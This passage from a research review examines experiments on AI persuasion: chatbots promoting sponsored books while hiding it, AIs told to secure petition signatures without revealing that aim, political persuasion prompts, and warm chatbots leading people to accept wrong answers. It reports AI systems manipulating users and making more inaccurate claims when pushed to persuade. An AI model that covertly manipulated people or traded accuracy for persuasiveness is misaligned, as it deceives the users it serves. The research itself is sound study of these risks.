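After people chose a book, Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 in place of it. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in each version, with no significant differences between versions. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, because people who had only gone along with a recommendation would have taken the dollar more often.

That may be right, but the test is coarse. Roughly two-thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book that typically cost seven times as much, and almost everyone in a pilot took $2, so many of them can't have wanted their book much, whoever recommended it. The sponsored books were also picked at random from the results, so a participant the chatbot persuaded may have ended up with a book she liked about as much as the one she would have picked alone. The estimates are also imprecise. The persuaded group kept their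 books 4.6 percentage points more often than the search group, with an interval from −4.7 to 13.8.

The researchers then told everyone which books the shop had promoted and let them choose again between book and cash. The share keeping the book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups. The drop in the search group could be due to chance.

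The five-point change understates regret among people who kept their book, because most people had already taken the money and had no book to give up. In the openly persuasive version, about 152 people had kept their book. Once they knew about the promotion, 26 of them, or roughly one in six, switched to cash, while 5 people switched the other way.

The labelled group changed their minds just as often, even though they had already known about the sponsorship. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants learned more from the debriefing than from the labels, because the debriefing described the chatbot's behaviour as manipulation. Some people may also have returned the book simply because a researcher had just told them they had been manipulated. Offering to swap it for another book might have distinguished people who had second thoughts about the book from those who were annoyed at the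 shop.

The researchers had trouble delivering e-books and paid people the retail price of the book instead. They discovered the problem only after collecting the data, so everyone had made their choices believing the books were real.

### Detecting the promotion

The detection figures need careful interpretation because they combine two abilities, noticing bias and identifying the sponsored products. Salvi and colleagues first asked people whether they had noticed any bias. People who said yes then named the products they thought the shop was promoting, and their score was the share of those products that were actually sponsored. Everyone else scored zero.

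With open persuasion, 22.3% of people noticed bias, and on average 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the overall accuracy of 17.9%. Most failures came from not suspecting anything, since people who did could usually tell which products were sponsored. With concealment, 14.6% noticed bias, and on average 68.0% of the products they named were sponsored.

In the search version, 11.7% of people reported bias, but 24.4% of the products they named were sponsored, barely more than guessing would produce. Some people will apparently report bias in any shop, so a researcher who asks only "Did you notice anything?" will overestimate how many people detected the promotion.

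Everyone in the group given labels had read a warning, yet only 39.9% reported bias. Some may have missed the labels, and others may have thought that a promotion the shop admits to doesn't count as bias.

### Selling without a test of emotional skill

The experiment shows that chatbots can redirect choices, but not how much emotional skill contributed, because Salvi and colleagues did not vary how well the chatbots recognised or responded to readers' feelings. They used text-analysis software to measure the emotional tone of the book descriptions, but a tone score doesn't measure whether the wording suited a reader's feelings. Their coding scheme for sales tactics grouped emotional language with superlatives, intensifiers and directives, so "deeply moving" and "must-read" counted as the same tactic.

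The tactic closest to emotional skill was personalisation, which meant linking a book to tastes the reader had mentioned. In the openly persuasive version, the chatbots personalised their descriptions of sponsored books 65 percentage points more often than those of other books. When the researchers compared conversations and accounted for the other tactics, those that personalised only the sponsored books were 11.8 percentage points more likely to succeed than those that treated all books alike (3.8 to 19.8).

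However, remembering that someone loves slow-burning romances is a different skill from recognising that she is lonely. The chatbots also determined when to personalise. A reader who chatted at length about her favourite novels gave the chatbot more information to use, and she may have been more willing to take its advice even without personalisation.

### The persuasion rate

An increase of 10 percentage points is more impressive if few people were left to persuade. If 85% of a town already votes, a campaign can raise turnout by at most 15 points. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, compared studies of advertising, voting and donations by converting their results into a persuasion rate, the share of people who change their behaviour out of those who receive a message and would not otherwise have acted:

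f = (yT − yC) / [(eT − eC) × (1 − y0)]

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that do what the persuader wants, and eT and eC are the shares that receive the message. y0 is the share that would have acted without any message. Researchers often can't observe y0, so they use yC instead.

A small change in turnout can come from a message that convinced a large share of the people it could have convinced. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a mailing that raises turnout by 1 percentage point. If 10% of the treatment group received it and 80% of people would have voted anyway, its persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.10 × 0.20), so it convinced 50% of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted.

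In the bookshop, everyone assigned to the persuasive chatbot used it, so the difference in exposure is 1. With the search page as the control group, the calculation is:

f = (0.612 − 0.224) / (1 − 0.224) = 0.50

The chatbot apparently persuaded half of the people who would not otherwise have picked a sponsored book. This persuasion rate is far higher than those in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's review. Before a 1998 election in New Haven, the rate was 15.6% for door-to-door canvassing and 1.0% for cards sent by post. A clothing shop that sent customers 17 catalogues instead of 12 had a rate between 4% and 7%. Door-to-door fundraising for a university centre had the highest of these rates, at 29.7%.

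The comparison overstates the chatbot's persuasiveness, partly because of the search baseline. The baseline should be the share of people who would pick a sponsored book with no promotion, but the search page also promoted sponsored books by putting them first. Its whole layout also differed from the chatbot's, so the 0.50 combines the effect of persuasion with the effect of moving from search to chat. Using the neutral chatbot as the baseline removes the difference in layout and gives (0.612 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268), or 0.47. The two figures are close only because placement had little effect. In a shop where the top search result attracted most of the sales, the choice of baseline could change the result greatly.

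A larger problem is that the unpersuaded people in the two settings differ. In an election, people who stay at home may have no interest in politics or no time to vote, and a canvasser has to overcome that. In the bookshop, the unpersuaded were people who would have picked one of the other books, perhaps with only a slight preference for it. They had come to choose a book, so switching to another one took no extra effort. The rate also doesn't measure extra sales, since a shop could redirect half of its customers to sponsored books and still sell the same number of books.

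The formula also relies on assumptions about who receives a message and how they react. *Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023) shows that the usual calculation does not, in general, give the true persuasion rate for any particular group. Random assignment and full exposure remove much of this problem in the bookshop experiment, but the chatbot could still have put some people off sponsored books. Out of 1,000 people, 224 would pick a sponsored book from the search page and 612 would do so with the persuasive chatbot. If the chatbot put nobody off, it won over 388 of the other 776, or 50%. If it put off 74 of the original 224, it must have won over 462 of the 776, or 60%.

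DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the persuasion rate depends on the quality of the message and on what people believed beforehand, so it is not a "deep parameter" that stays the same across settings. It is useful for putting results on a common scale, but a 50% rate for free e-books does not predict how many people a chatbot could persuade to buy a car seat.

### Real petitions and real money

Hackenburg and colleagues used a more demanding measure, a completed signature on a real petition. They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, and collected 17,950 sets of responses from 14,779 people, some of whom took part in both. Each experiment used eight petitions, on causes such as voting reform, facial recognition and the welfare of mother pigs.

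Participants rated their support for one petition and for the organisation behind it, then talked with an AI for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the AI had instructions to get participants to sign without revealing that aim. Control participants discussed a neutral subject, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Participants counted as having signed only if they then opened a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and submitted the form.

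The persuasion rate is the rise in signing divided by the share of people who would not have signed anyway, so the 19.7-point rise in the second experiment means a rate of at least 19.7%. The rise in the first experiment was 12.8 points. Better persuasion strategies do not explain all of the difference, because one prompt, which told the AI to supply facts about the issue, was used in both experiments, and its effect rose from about 12 points to 16. The second experiment also used newer models and some different petitions.

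The first experiment included three tests involving money. Participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give any part of it to the organisation. Persuasion raised the average gift by 8p, or 4.9 percentage points of the bonus. Participants could also raise 3p for the organisation each time they clicked on the screen, up to 100 times. The treatment group made 2.3 more clicks on average, worth about 7p, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. Participants could then redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The treatment group was 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the original organisation.

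In the second experiment, people decided who should receive 25p of the researchers' money, and persuasion made them 6.1 percentage points more likely to choose the organisation. The money was real, although the amounts were small. In another study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared how much money AI and professional canvassers could raise.

### The emotional activation prompt

The second experiment also compared eight persuasion strategies, with about 1,000 people assigned to each and 2,000 to the control group. For one strategy, emotional activation, the prompt told the AI to arouse empathy and moral outrage by using vivid imagery, asking people to take another's perspective and presenting the issue as an injustice. A second emotional strategy, anticipated regret, was to ask people to imagine how they would feel if they failed to act. The car seat chatbot used the same technique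 when it told the shopper that she would never forgive herself.

Other prompts instructed the AI to help people plan when and how they would sign (implementation intentions), to describe them as the kind of person who acts on their values (identity labelling), or to lead them through a series of growing commitments (commitment escalation). Two had the AI give information, either about the issue or about what one person's action could achieve. A combined prompt let the AI use any of these strategies.

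| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined | 23.7 pp |
| Implementation intentions | 21.2 pp |
| Commitment escalation | 20.6 pp |
| Emotional activation, anticipated regret, identity labelling and information about impact | between 16.2 and 20.6 pp each |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 pp |

Every strategy increased signing. Hackenburg and colleagues rank emotional activation below commitment escalation and above information about the issue, so it raised signing by between 16.2 and 20.6 points. Given the overall average of 19.7 points, the four strategies in the middle of the ranking must have averaged about 19. The strategies differed more than chance would explain, but with groups of this size, two equally good strategies could easily end up two or three points apart. An emotional appeal therefore seems to be an effective way to collect signatures, but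 not notably better than the alternatives.

The effect of emotional activation on attitudes is much less certain. Across the eight strategies, support for the petition rose by 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some of the smaller increases could be due to chance. The effect of emotional activation was somewhere in that range, so it could have been almost zero or larger than the experiment's average of 0.15.

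Hackenburg and colleagues asked people what they had felt, which many researchers who studied fear appeals did not do. After the conversation, participants rated how strongly they had experienced each process the prompts were meant to trigger. Each prompt generally scored highest on its own target, which suggests that the emotional prompt aroused emotion. But participants gave these ratings after deciding whether to sign, and someone who has just signed a petition about suffering pigs may remember being more moved than they were.

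The prompt also varied the use of emotional appeals, not emotional skill. An AI could follow the prompt by describing a cramped cage to everyone, even someone who had already said such descriptions made her want to leave the conversation. The researchers did not test whether the AI noticed such remarks or responded to them well.

### When attitudes and actions part ways

The first experiment tested 15 versions, made by giving each of five AI models three kinds of persuasive prompt. Across these versions, the correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was near zero (0.05). Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. In both experiments, the versions that raised support most were not reliably the ones that collected the most signatures.

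This correlation is across versions of a conversation, so it doesn't directly measure differences between individuals. A person whose support rose sharply may still have been more likely to sign than someone whose support didn't change. On average, the conversations raised both support and signing, so a correlation near zero doesn't mean they failed.

The main weakness is the small number of versions. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, and the one for 0.18 runs from −0.60 to 0.79. The second result is therefore compatible with even a strong positive relationship. Each effect is also estimated with error, which tends to pull a correlation towards zero. In the first experiment, each version had only a little over 400 participants, so some of the apparent differences in signing were surely noise. In the second,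 the strategies' effects on signing were all within 7.5 points of one another, which left little variation for attitudes to predict.

Results for the prompt that supplied facts about the issue are better evidence that effects on attitudes and signing differ, because they don't rely on a handful of points on a graph. In the first experiment, this prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other prompts, but it raised signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second experiment, the same strategy was among the best at changing attitudes but came last for signatures.

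People's reports of how much they had learned fit this pattern. In the first experiment, versions that people said taught them more also changed attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87), but they did not produce more signatures (−0.15). The correlations in the second experiment were almost identical (0.85 and −0.16). The strong correlations show that the researchers measured the attitude effects well enough to detect a relationship, but the signing effects could still have been too noisy to reveal one.

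One likely explanation is that attitudes changed mostly among non-supporters, while the extra signatures came mostly from supporters. Someone who has never thought about pig farming may need facts before they care, but someone who already cares may need only a link and a reason to sign today. Political scientists call changing people's minds persuasion and getting supporters to act mobilisation, and a conversation that is good at one may be mediocre at the other.

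Hackenburg and colleagues found that starting near the top of the scale did not explain why supporters' attitudes changed so little. The split is less certain than the main results because it came from an exploratory analysis. If the split is real, a test that measures only attitudes would miss much of an AI's influence on people who already agree with it, who may be the easiest to persuade to act.

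### Cheap actions

Signing a petition takes a minute and brings some unwanted emails, and choosing between free e-books takes even less commitment. Participants in both sets of experiments were also paid for their time and already had the book or the form in front of them. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to harder decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated or change one's diet. Salvi and colleagues note that they tested one cheap product in a single session, and that shoppers normally weigh a purchase against its cost.

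The first petition experiment is a poor test of whether cost makes people harder to persuade. Persuasion raised signing by 12.8 percentage points and the share of the bonus donated by 4.9 points, but a percentage of people can't be compared with a percentage of money. The AI had also been told to ask for a signature, so any donation was partly a side effect. In a fairer test, the same AI would ask each person for 50p, £5 or £50 of their own money, and researchers would check a month later how many had asked for it back.

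## Emotional strategies against factual argument in AI conversations

A chatbot meant to persuade people can recite evidence, tell a moving story, appeal to their values, or ask questions and listen. In the petition experiments, the chatbot prompted to arouse empathy and outrage collected signatures about as well as chatbots given most other prompts, but its effect on attitudes was unclear. In larger experiments on political attitudes, facts usually changed attitudes more than stories, appeals to values or listening did.

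### Eight prompts for a political argument

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated a political position on three 0–100 scales, discussed it with an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The 19 AI models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025.

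The AI received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and the table compares the other seven prompts with this baseline. The effects are averages across the three experiments, and the claim counts come from the last experiment, which used the newest models.

| Prompt | Instruction to the AI | Effect compared with basic prompt | Checkable claims per conversation |
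|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Give many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 pp | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Use any of the other strategies, or none | +1.37 pp | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use techniques from debates in Parliament | +1.26 pp | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 pp | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 pp | 6.9 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
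| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's core values | −0.78 pp | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 pp | 2.4 |

The basic prompt moved people 8.3 points, and the information prompt moved them 10.6 points, or 27% more. Storytelling did no better than using no strategy. Deep canvassing, which had changed voters' attitudes in doorstep conversations, moved people least, by roughly 7 points.

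None of the eight prompts was an instruction to make a plain emotional appeal. Stories and questions about someone's experience often stir feelings, but no prompt included instructions to frighten people or make them feel guilty. The experiments are therefore much better evidence about storytelling and listening than about fear or guilt.

Knowing more about the person also helped only slightly. Some AIs received the participant's initial rating and reasons, and others were also trained on details such as age and political party. Across these methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). However, the personal details did not include how the person felt during the conversation, which an emotionally skilled persuader would presumably use.

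### Claim density

To find out why the information prompt worked, the researchers measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made in a conversation. For example, "rents rose by 8% last year" would count as a claim, but "everyone deserves a home" would not. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of messages, its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87).

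Prompts that produced more claims generally persuaded people more. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts, its interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The prompts that left participants feeling they had learned a lot also tended to change their attitudes most.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. In the last experiment, the norms prompt produced nearly eight more claims than the basic prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, it should have been about 2.3 points more persuasive, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive. Deep canvassing produced two fewer claims than the basic prompt, which should have made it about 0.6 points less persuasive, but it was 3.5 points less persuasive. Moral reframing also lost more than its claim count would predict. These strategies seem to have had some further disadvantage,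 perhaps because asking about someone's views takes up much of a nine-minute conversation.

Models that made more claims weren't always more persuasive. With the information prompt, Grok 3 made 35 claims per conversation and moved people 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved them 15.5. Choosing relevant claims and explaining them well presumably matter too.

### More claims, less accuracy

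A checkable claim can be false. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and it gave 81% of them more than 50. Accuracy fell when the AI had instructions to use information:

| Model in the last experiment | Accurate claims, other prompts | Accurate claims, information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 90% | 84% |
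| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 72% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| Grok 3 | 73% | 45% |

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation. These conversations moved people 15.9 points and contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate. Across all conditions, conversations averaged 5.6 claims, 16% of which were inaccurate.

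The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. That is a weak test because the rise was so small. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also did not predict extra persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

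### AI against debaters and canvassers

Skilled people might use stories and listening better than an AI does. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared skilled people with AI in four experiments, which included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 members of the public. The first three experiments measured attitudes to ten UK policies. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

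The best human persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the policies and did about eight hours of paid research. All of them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
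| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

In these three experiments, the AI always had instructions to provide information, while the human persuaders could argue however they liked. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on telling stories, appealing to the other person's values, or asking questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

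This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised one because the persuaders chose their own approach. A debater might turn to a story only after facts have failed, which would make stories look less effective than they are. Still, the result is consistent with the randomised video experiment in which better listening did not change attitudes.

### An AI at human speed

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more claims, but they did not clearly become more persuasive.

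Making the AI reply more slowly and briefly made much more difference. It normally replied in less than a second with 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds and averaged 54 words. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made one version of the AI wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words. This version only tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

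The restrictions cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of it fell as well:

| Rating of the AI (0–100) | Change after the restrictions |
|---|---|
| Strength of its arguments | −11.8 |
| How much the participant learned | −11.8 |
| Feeling understood | −6.8 |
| Enjoyment | −6.4 |
| How human it seemed | +7.5 |

The researchers take the larger falls in learning and argument strength as evidence that the AI's advantage came from information. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of information. People also felt less understood, perhaps because a 55-word reply leaves little room to acknowledge what they said, and they had to wait a minute and a half for each message. Either change could explain part of the lost persuasion.

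Claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. But it doesn't easily explain why the slowed AI only tied with the coached debaters. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made four or five after coaching. The slowed AI made well over twice as many but was no more persuasive. Either extra claims soon become less useful, or the debaters had some other strength that made up for having fewer facts.

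Participants were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and false claims were associated with feeling informed as strongly as true claims were.

### A £1 donation

The fourth experiment should have suited emotional persuasion better, because it was about donating to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it after the conversation.

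The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain what an individual donation achieves. It raised donations by 21.3p on average over the control group, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6p. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who did gave more.

Afterwards, participants rated how much their partner had used each of seven ways of encouraging donations, including arousing emotion and making them think about future regret. They rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven, although it had been prompted to use only one, and also found it more empathetic. One possible explanation is that facts about what a pound can do for a child may well be moving. Another, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge, is that people who had just decided to give may have rated everything about the conversation more highly.

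The result does not show that factual arguments raise more money than emotional appeals, because no AI in the experiment had an emotional prompt. The canvassers also had to type to strangers, who could not hear or see them as they would in person.

### What remained months later

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. In the attitude experiments, 2,782 people answered, most of them about ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

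Most of the persuasion therefore disappeared, though the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as human persuaders did. This is mild evidence against the idea that the AI persuaded people simply by overwhelming them with long, rapid messages, since attitudes formed with little thought usually fade faster. But it doesn't show whether the effects of facts last longer than those of stories, because the AI used the information prompt throughout.

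### Whether stories last longer

The best-known result in favour of stories comes from a master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), in which GPT-3.5 argued for legalising the sale of kidneys. The 632 American participants either wrote a paragraph about their own view or had a short conversation in which the chatbot used one of four kinds of argument. The utilitarian argument was that legalisation would save lives, and the deontological argument was that people have a right to make decisions about their own bodies. The narrative argument told the story of Leila, a woman in a mountain village who needed a kidney. The emotional argument combined dread with hope. The chatbot asked participants to imagine an endless wait for a transplant, then described the relief that a legal market would bring.

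All four versions changed attitudes at first. The table shows the change from the starting rating in standardised units. The narrative version's initial change was calculated from the thesis's test results.

| Argument | Straight after | One week | Seven weeks | Eighteen weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Deontological | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Emotional | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
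| Narrative | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Sheen concludes that only narrative arguments still worked after seven weeks, because only that change was statistically significant (p = 0.045). But the utilitarian and emotional changes were almost as large, at 0.19 and 0.18, and fell just short of significance. A direct test found no significant difference between the groups' changes (p = 0.77). By eighteen weeks the narrative change was no longer significant either, and the utilitarian change was slightly larger.

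The chatbot itself may not have had a lasting effect. At seven weeks, the people who had talked to it had not changed significantly more than those who had written a paragraph. The experiment is not good evidence that stories have an advantage, though with fewer than 100 people left in each chatbot group, it could easily have missed a useful one.

The emotional version was also a poor example of emotional skill. In a typical exchange, a user asks whether poor people would be exploited, and the chatbot asks the user to think of "families torn apart" by kidney disease before it mentions regulation. It responds to a worry about one group's suffering by describing another's. A more skilful chatbot might have taken the worry seriously first.

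### Emotional wording and bad arguments

Emotion can affect how well people judge an argument even when it hardly changes how convincing they find it. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) started with 200 short arguments, each containing a fallacy (an error in reasoning). One was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more people are keeping them. The researchers then instructed AI models to add emotional words, images or anecdotes and leave the reasoning unchanged. The ferret argument gained a sentence about the joy of watching ferrets dart around a room.

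Three people read each of the 1,000 original and emotionally rewritten arguments and tried to name the fallacy. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong answers, fell from 0.56 for the originals to about 0.48 for the emotional versions. They recognised about 91% of the originals as fallacious, compared with 86% of the emotional versions. Yet they rated the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing.

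Readers were worst at naming fallacies when they said they felt fear or sadness, and best when they felt enjoyment. They also found arguments that aroused any of these three emotions more convincing. These links are correlations, and a reader may feel afraid because an argument already seems sound. The readers judged single paragraphs and did not discuss them with anyone. A chatbot that used emotional wording might make its errors harder to notice without changing many more minds, but that would need testing in a conversation.

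### Why facts did better

One explanation is that AI models are bad at emotional persuasion. In an initial check by Chen and colleagues, the emotion that people saw in a rewritten argument differed from the intended one in 74% of cases. The storytelling prompt asked for personal experiences, which an AI doesn't have. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations to check whether the models followed their prompts, and each prompt scored highest on its own strategy. But an AI judge can recognise that a message contains a story even if the story wouldn't move anyone.

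Deep canvassing did worst in the last experiment, which used only advanced commercial models. It trailed the basic prompt by 3.5 points, compared with 0.7 in the experiment before. This suggests that the models weren't simply too weak, since better ones should then have narrowed the gap. The newer models may have been especially good at supplying facts, so any strategy that kept them from doing so would have reduced persuasion more. They are all old by the standards of late 2026, though, and current models might tell much better stories.

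Emotional strategies may also work less well in text, because a chatbot has only words, while a canvasser on a doorstep can pause, look concerned or let their voice crack. This could explain why even the people in the expert study gained nothing from stories and listening. But listening didn't help over video either, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. The medium probably explains some of the gap, but there is little evidence that it explains most of it.

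The choice of topics seems a more important limitation. Few people have looked closely at most of the 707 political issues, so a chatbot can easily tell them something new. In the expert study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the policy and 5.4 among those who knew more. Facts may be less useful when someone already agrees and only needs a reason to act, as the petition experiments suggested.

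Instructing an AI to use emotion can also unintentionally reduce the number of facts it gives. The election experiments in Canada and Poland had a similar problem because the AI replaced its facts with stories. A better experiment would keep the same facts in every conversation and add a story or an emotional appeal to some conversations. All the conversations would also need to be equally long, since the added material could otherwise make the AI more persuasive simply by taking more time.

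### What models do without instructions

Most people who use a chatbot haven't asked it to persuade them, and its developer may not have either. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined which persuasive techniques five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, use without being asked. They simulated 6,000 conversations based on Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. One AI played the user, and another labelled the techniques in the replies.

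Nearly every model reply contained at least one persuasion technique, partly because the definition of persuasion was very broad. It included compliments and encouragement, such as telling an exhausted student that she can get through the term. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69% of the models' replies, compared with 23% of popular human replies to the same Reddit posts. People used negative emotional appeals and personal testimony more often than the models did.

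When Poungpeth and colleagues explicitly told the models to persuade, the models used logic even more often, in 77% of replies. They invited users to reflect on the question in only 3.7% of replies, a drop of 17.6 percentage points. Models apparently tend to use argument even when other strategies are allowed, which may be one reason they are less practised at emotional persuasion.

Mental health was the exception, with encouragement in 53% of replies, compared with 20% overall. Positive emotional appeals, affirmation and compliments were also more common. The models' approach depended far more on the topic than on the simulated user's manner, although users who vented their feelings got more encouragement. Qwen3 used positive emotional appeals most often, while Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on logic and evidence.

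Encouragement is often the right response to someone who is struggling, but Poungpeth and colleagues worry that it could also reinforce a harmful belief or put someone off seeking professional help. Their audit can't show how often either happens, because no real person read the replies.

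## Whether a warm or empathetic manner makes an AI more persuasive

Prompts that told the AI to use storytelling or deep canvassing also changed how many facts it gave. A few fairly small experiments come closer to testing manner alone, and they give little reason to think a friendly manner makes a chatbot much more persuasive.

### The same arguments in four styles

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 UK adults to read an expert assessment of a flood-barrier project in a fictional city. Because the project was invented, participants had no existing opinion about it. The assessment recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant, which argued that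 the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

The assistant used the same pre-written arguments with everyone. The plain version gave a one-sentence answer, three bullet points and an invitation to reconsider the budget. The warm version added emojis and praise such as "Great question". The tailored version mentioned the participant's job, studies or hobbies and drew analogies from them, so a nurse might read that flood sensors work like a patient monitor. The researchers combined the two features in a 2 × 2 design, with about 100 people in each group, to see whether the effect of warmth depended on tailoring.

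| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Share of initial approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 60.3% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54.2% |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 57.5% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56.4% |

The neutral, untailored assistant persuaded people most. Without tailoring, warmth made the assistant 7.7 points less persuasive (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.3), after adjustment for participants' characteristics. With tailoring, the warm assistant was 4.0 points more persuasive than the neutral one, but this could easily be chance (−2.6 to 10.6). Averaged over both comparisons, warmth had no detectable effect (−1.9 points, interval −6.5 to 2.8), so this experiment does not show that warmth generally backfires. The interaction between warmth and tailoring was statistically significant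 (p = 0.014), but the pattern is odd and needs to be replicated because it comes from a single experiment.

Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations, none of which they tested. Emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, and praise or tailoring may have revealed that it was trying to persuade. References to someone's background may seem natural from a friendly assistant but strange from a neutral one, which could explain why warmth and tailoring worked better together. Tailoring made answers about 21 words longer whether or not the assistant was warm, so length alone can't explain the pattern.

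The assistant's style made no detectable difference to decisions. In every group, more than half of those who had approved the budget changed their minds. But each group had only 68 to 78 initial approvers, so the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points. The decision also had no consequences for anyone. Every group heard counterarguments, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change the conversation caused.

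The warmth was also superficial, consisting only of greetings, praise and emojis. Participants already found the neutral assistants fairly warm, rating them 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for the warm ones. A chatbot that noticed a participant's worry about flooding and responded to it might have had a different effect.

### Warm wording and wrong answers

Warmth might matter more when people are unsure whom to believe. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and half of its suggestions were wrong. For some participants, the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and offered to explore the topic further. The researchers produced these answers by rewording those of a neutral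 chatbot, so both versions gave the same information.

Participants could check the answers however they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether they asked the chatbot more questions, consulted another AI or visited non-AI websites. Whether people checked depended mostly on the person. For example, 82 people visited non-AI websites for all six questions, and 63 never did.

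When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people chose its answer (odds ratio 2.1, interval roughly 1.1 to 3.9). Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one.

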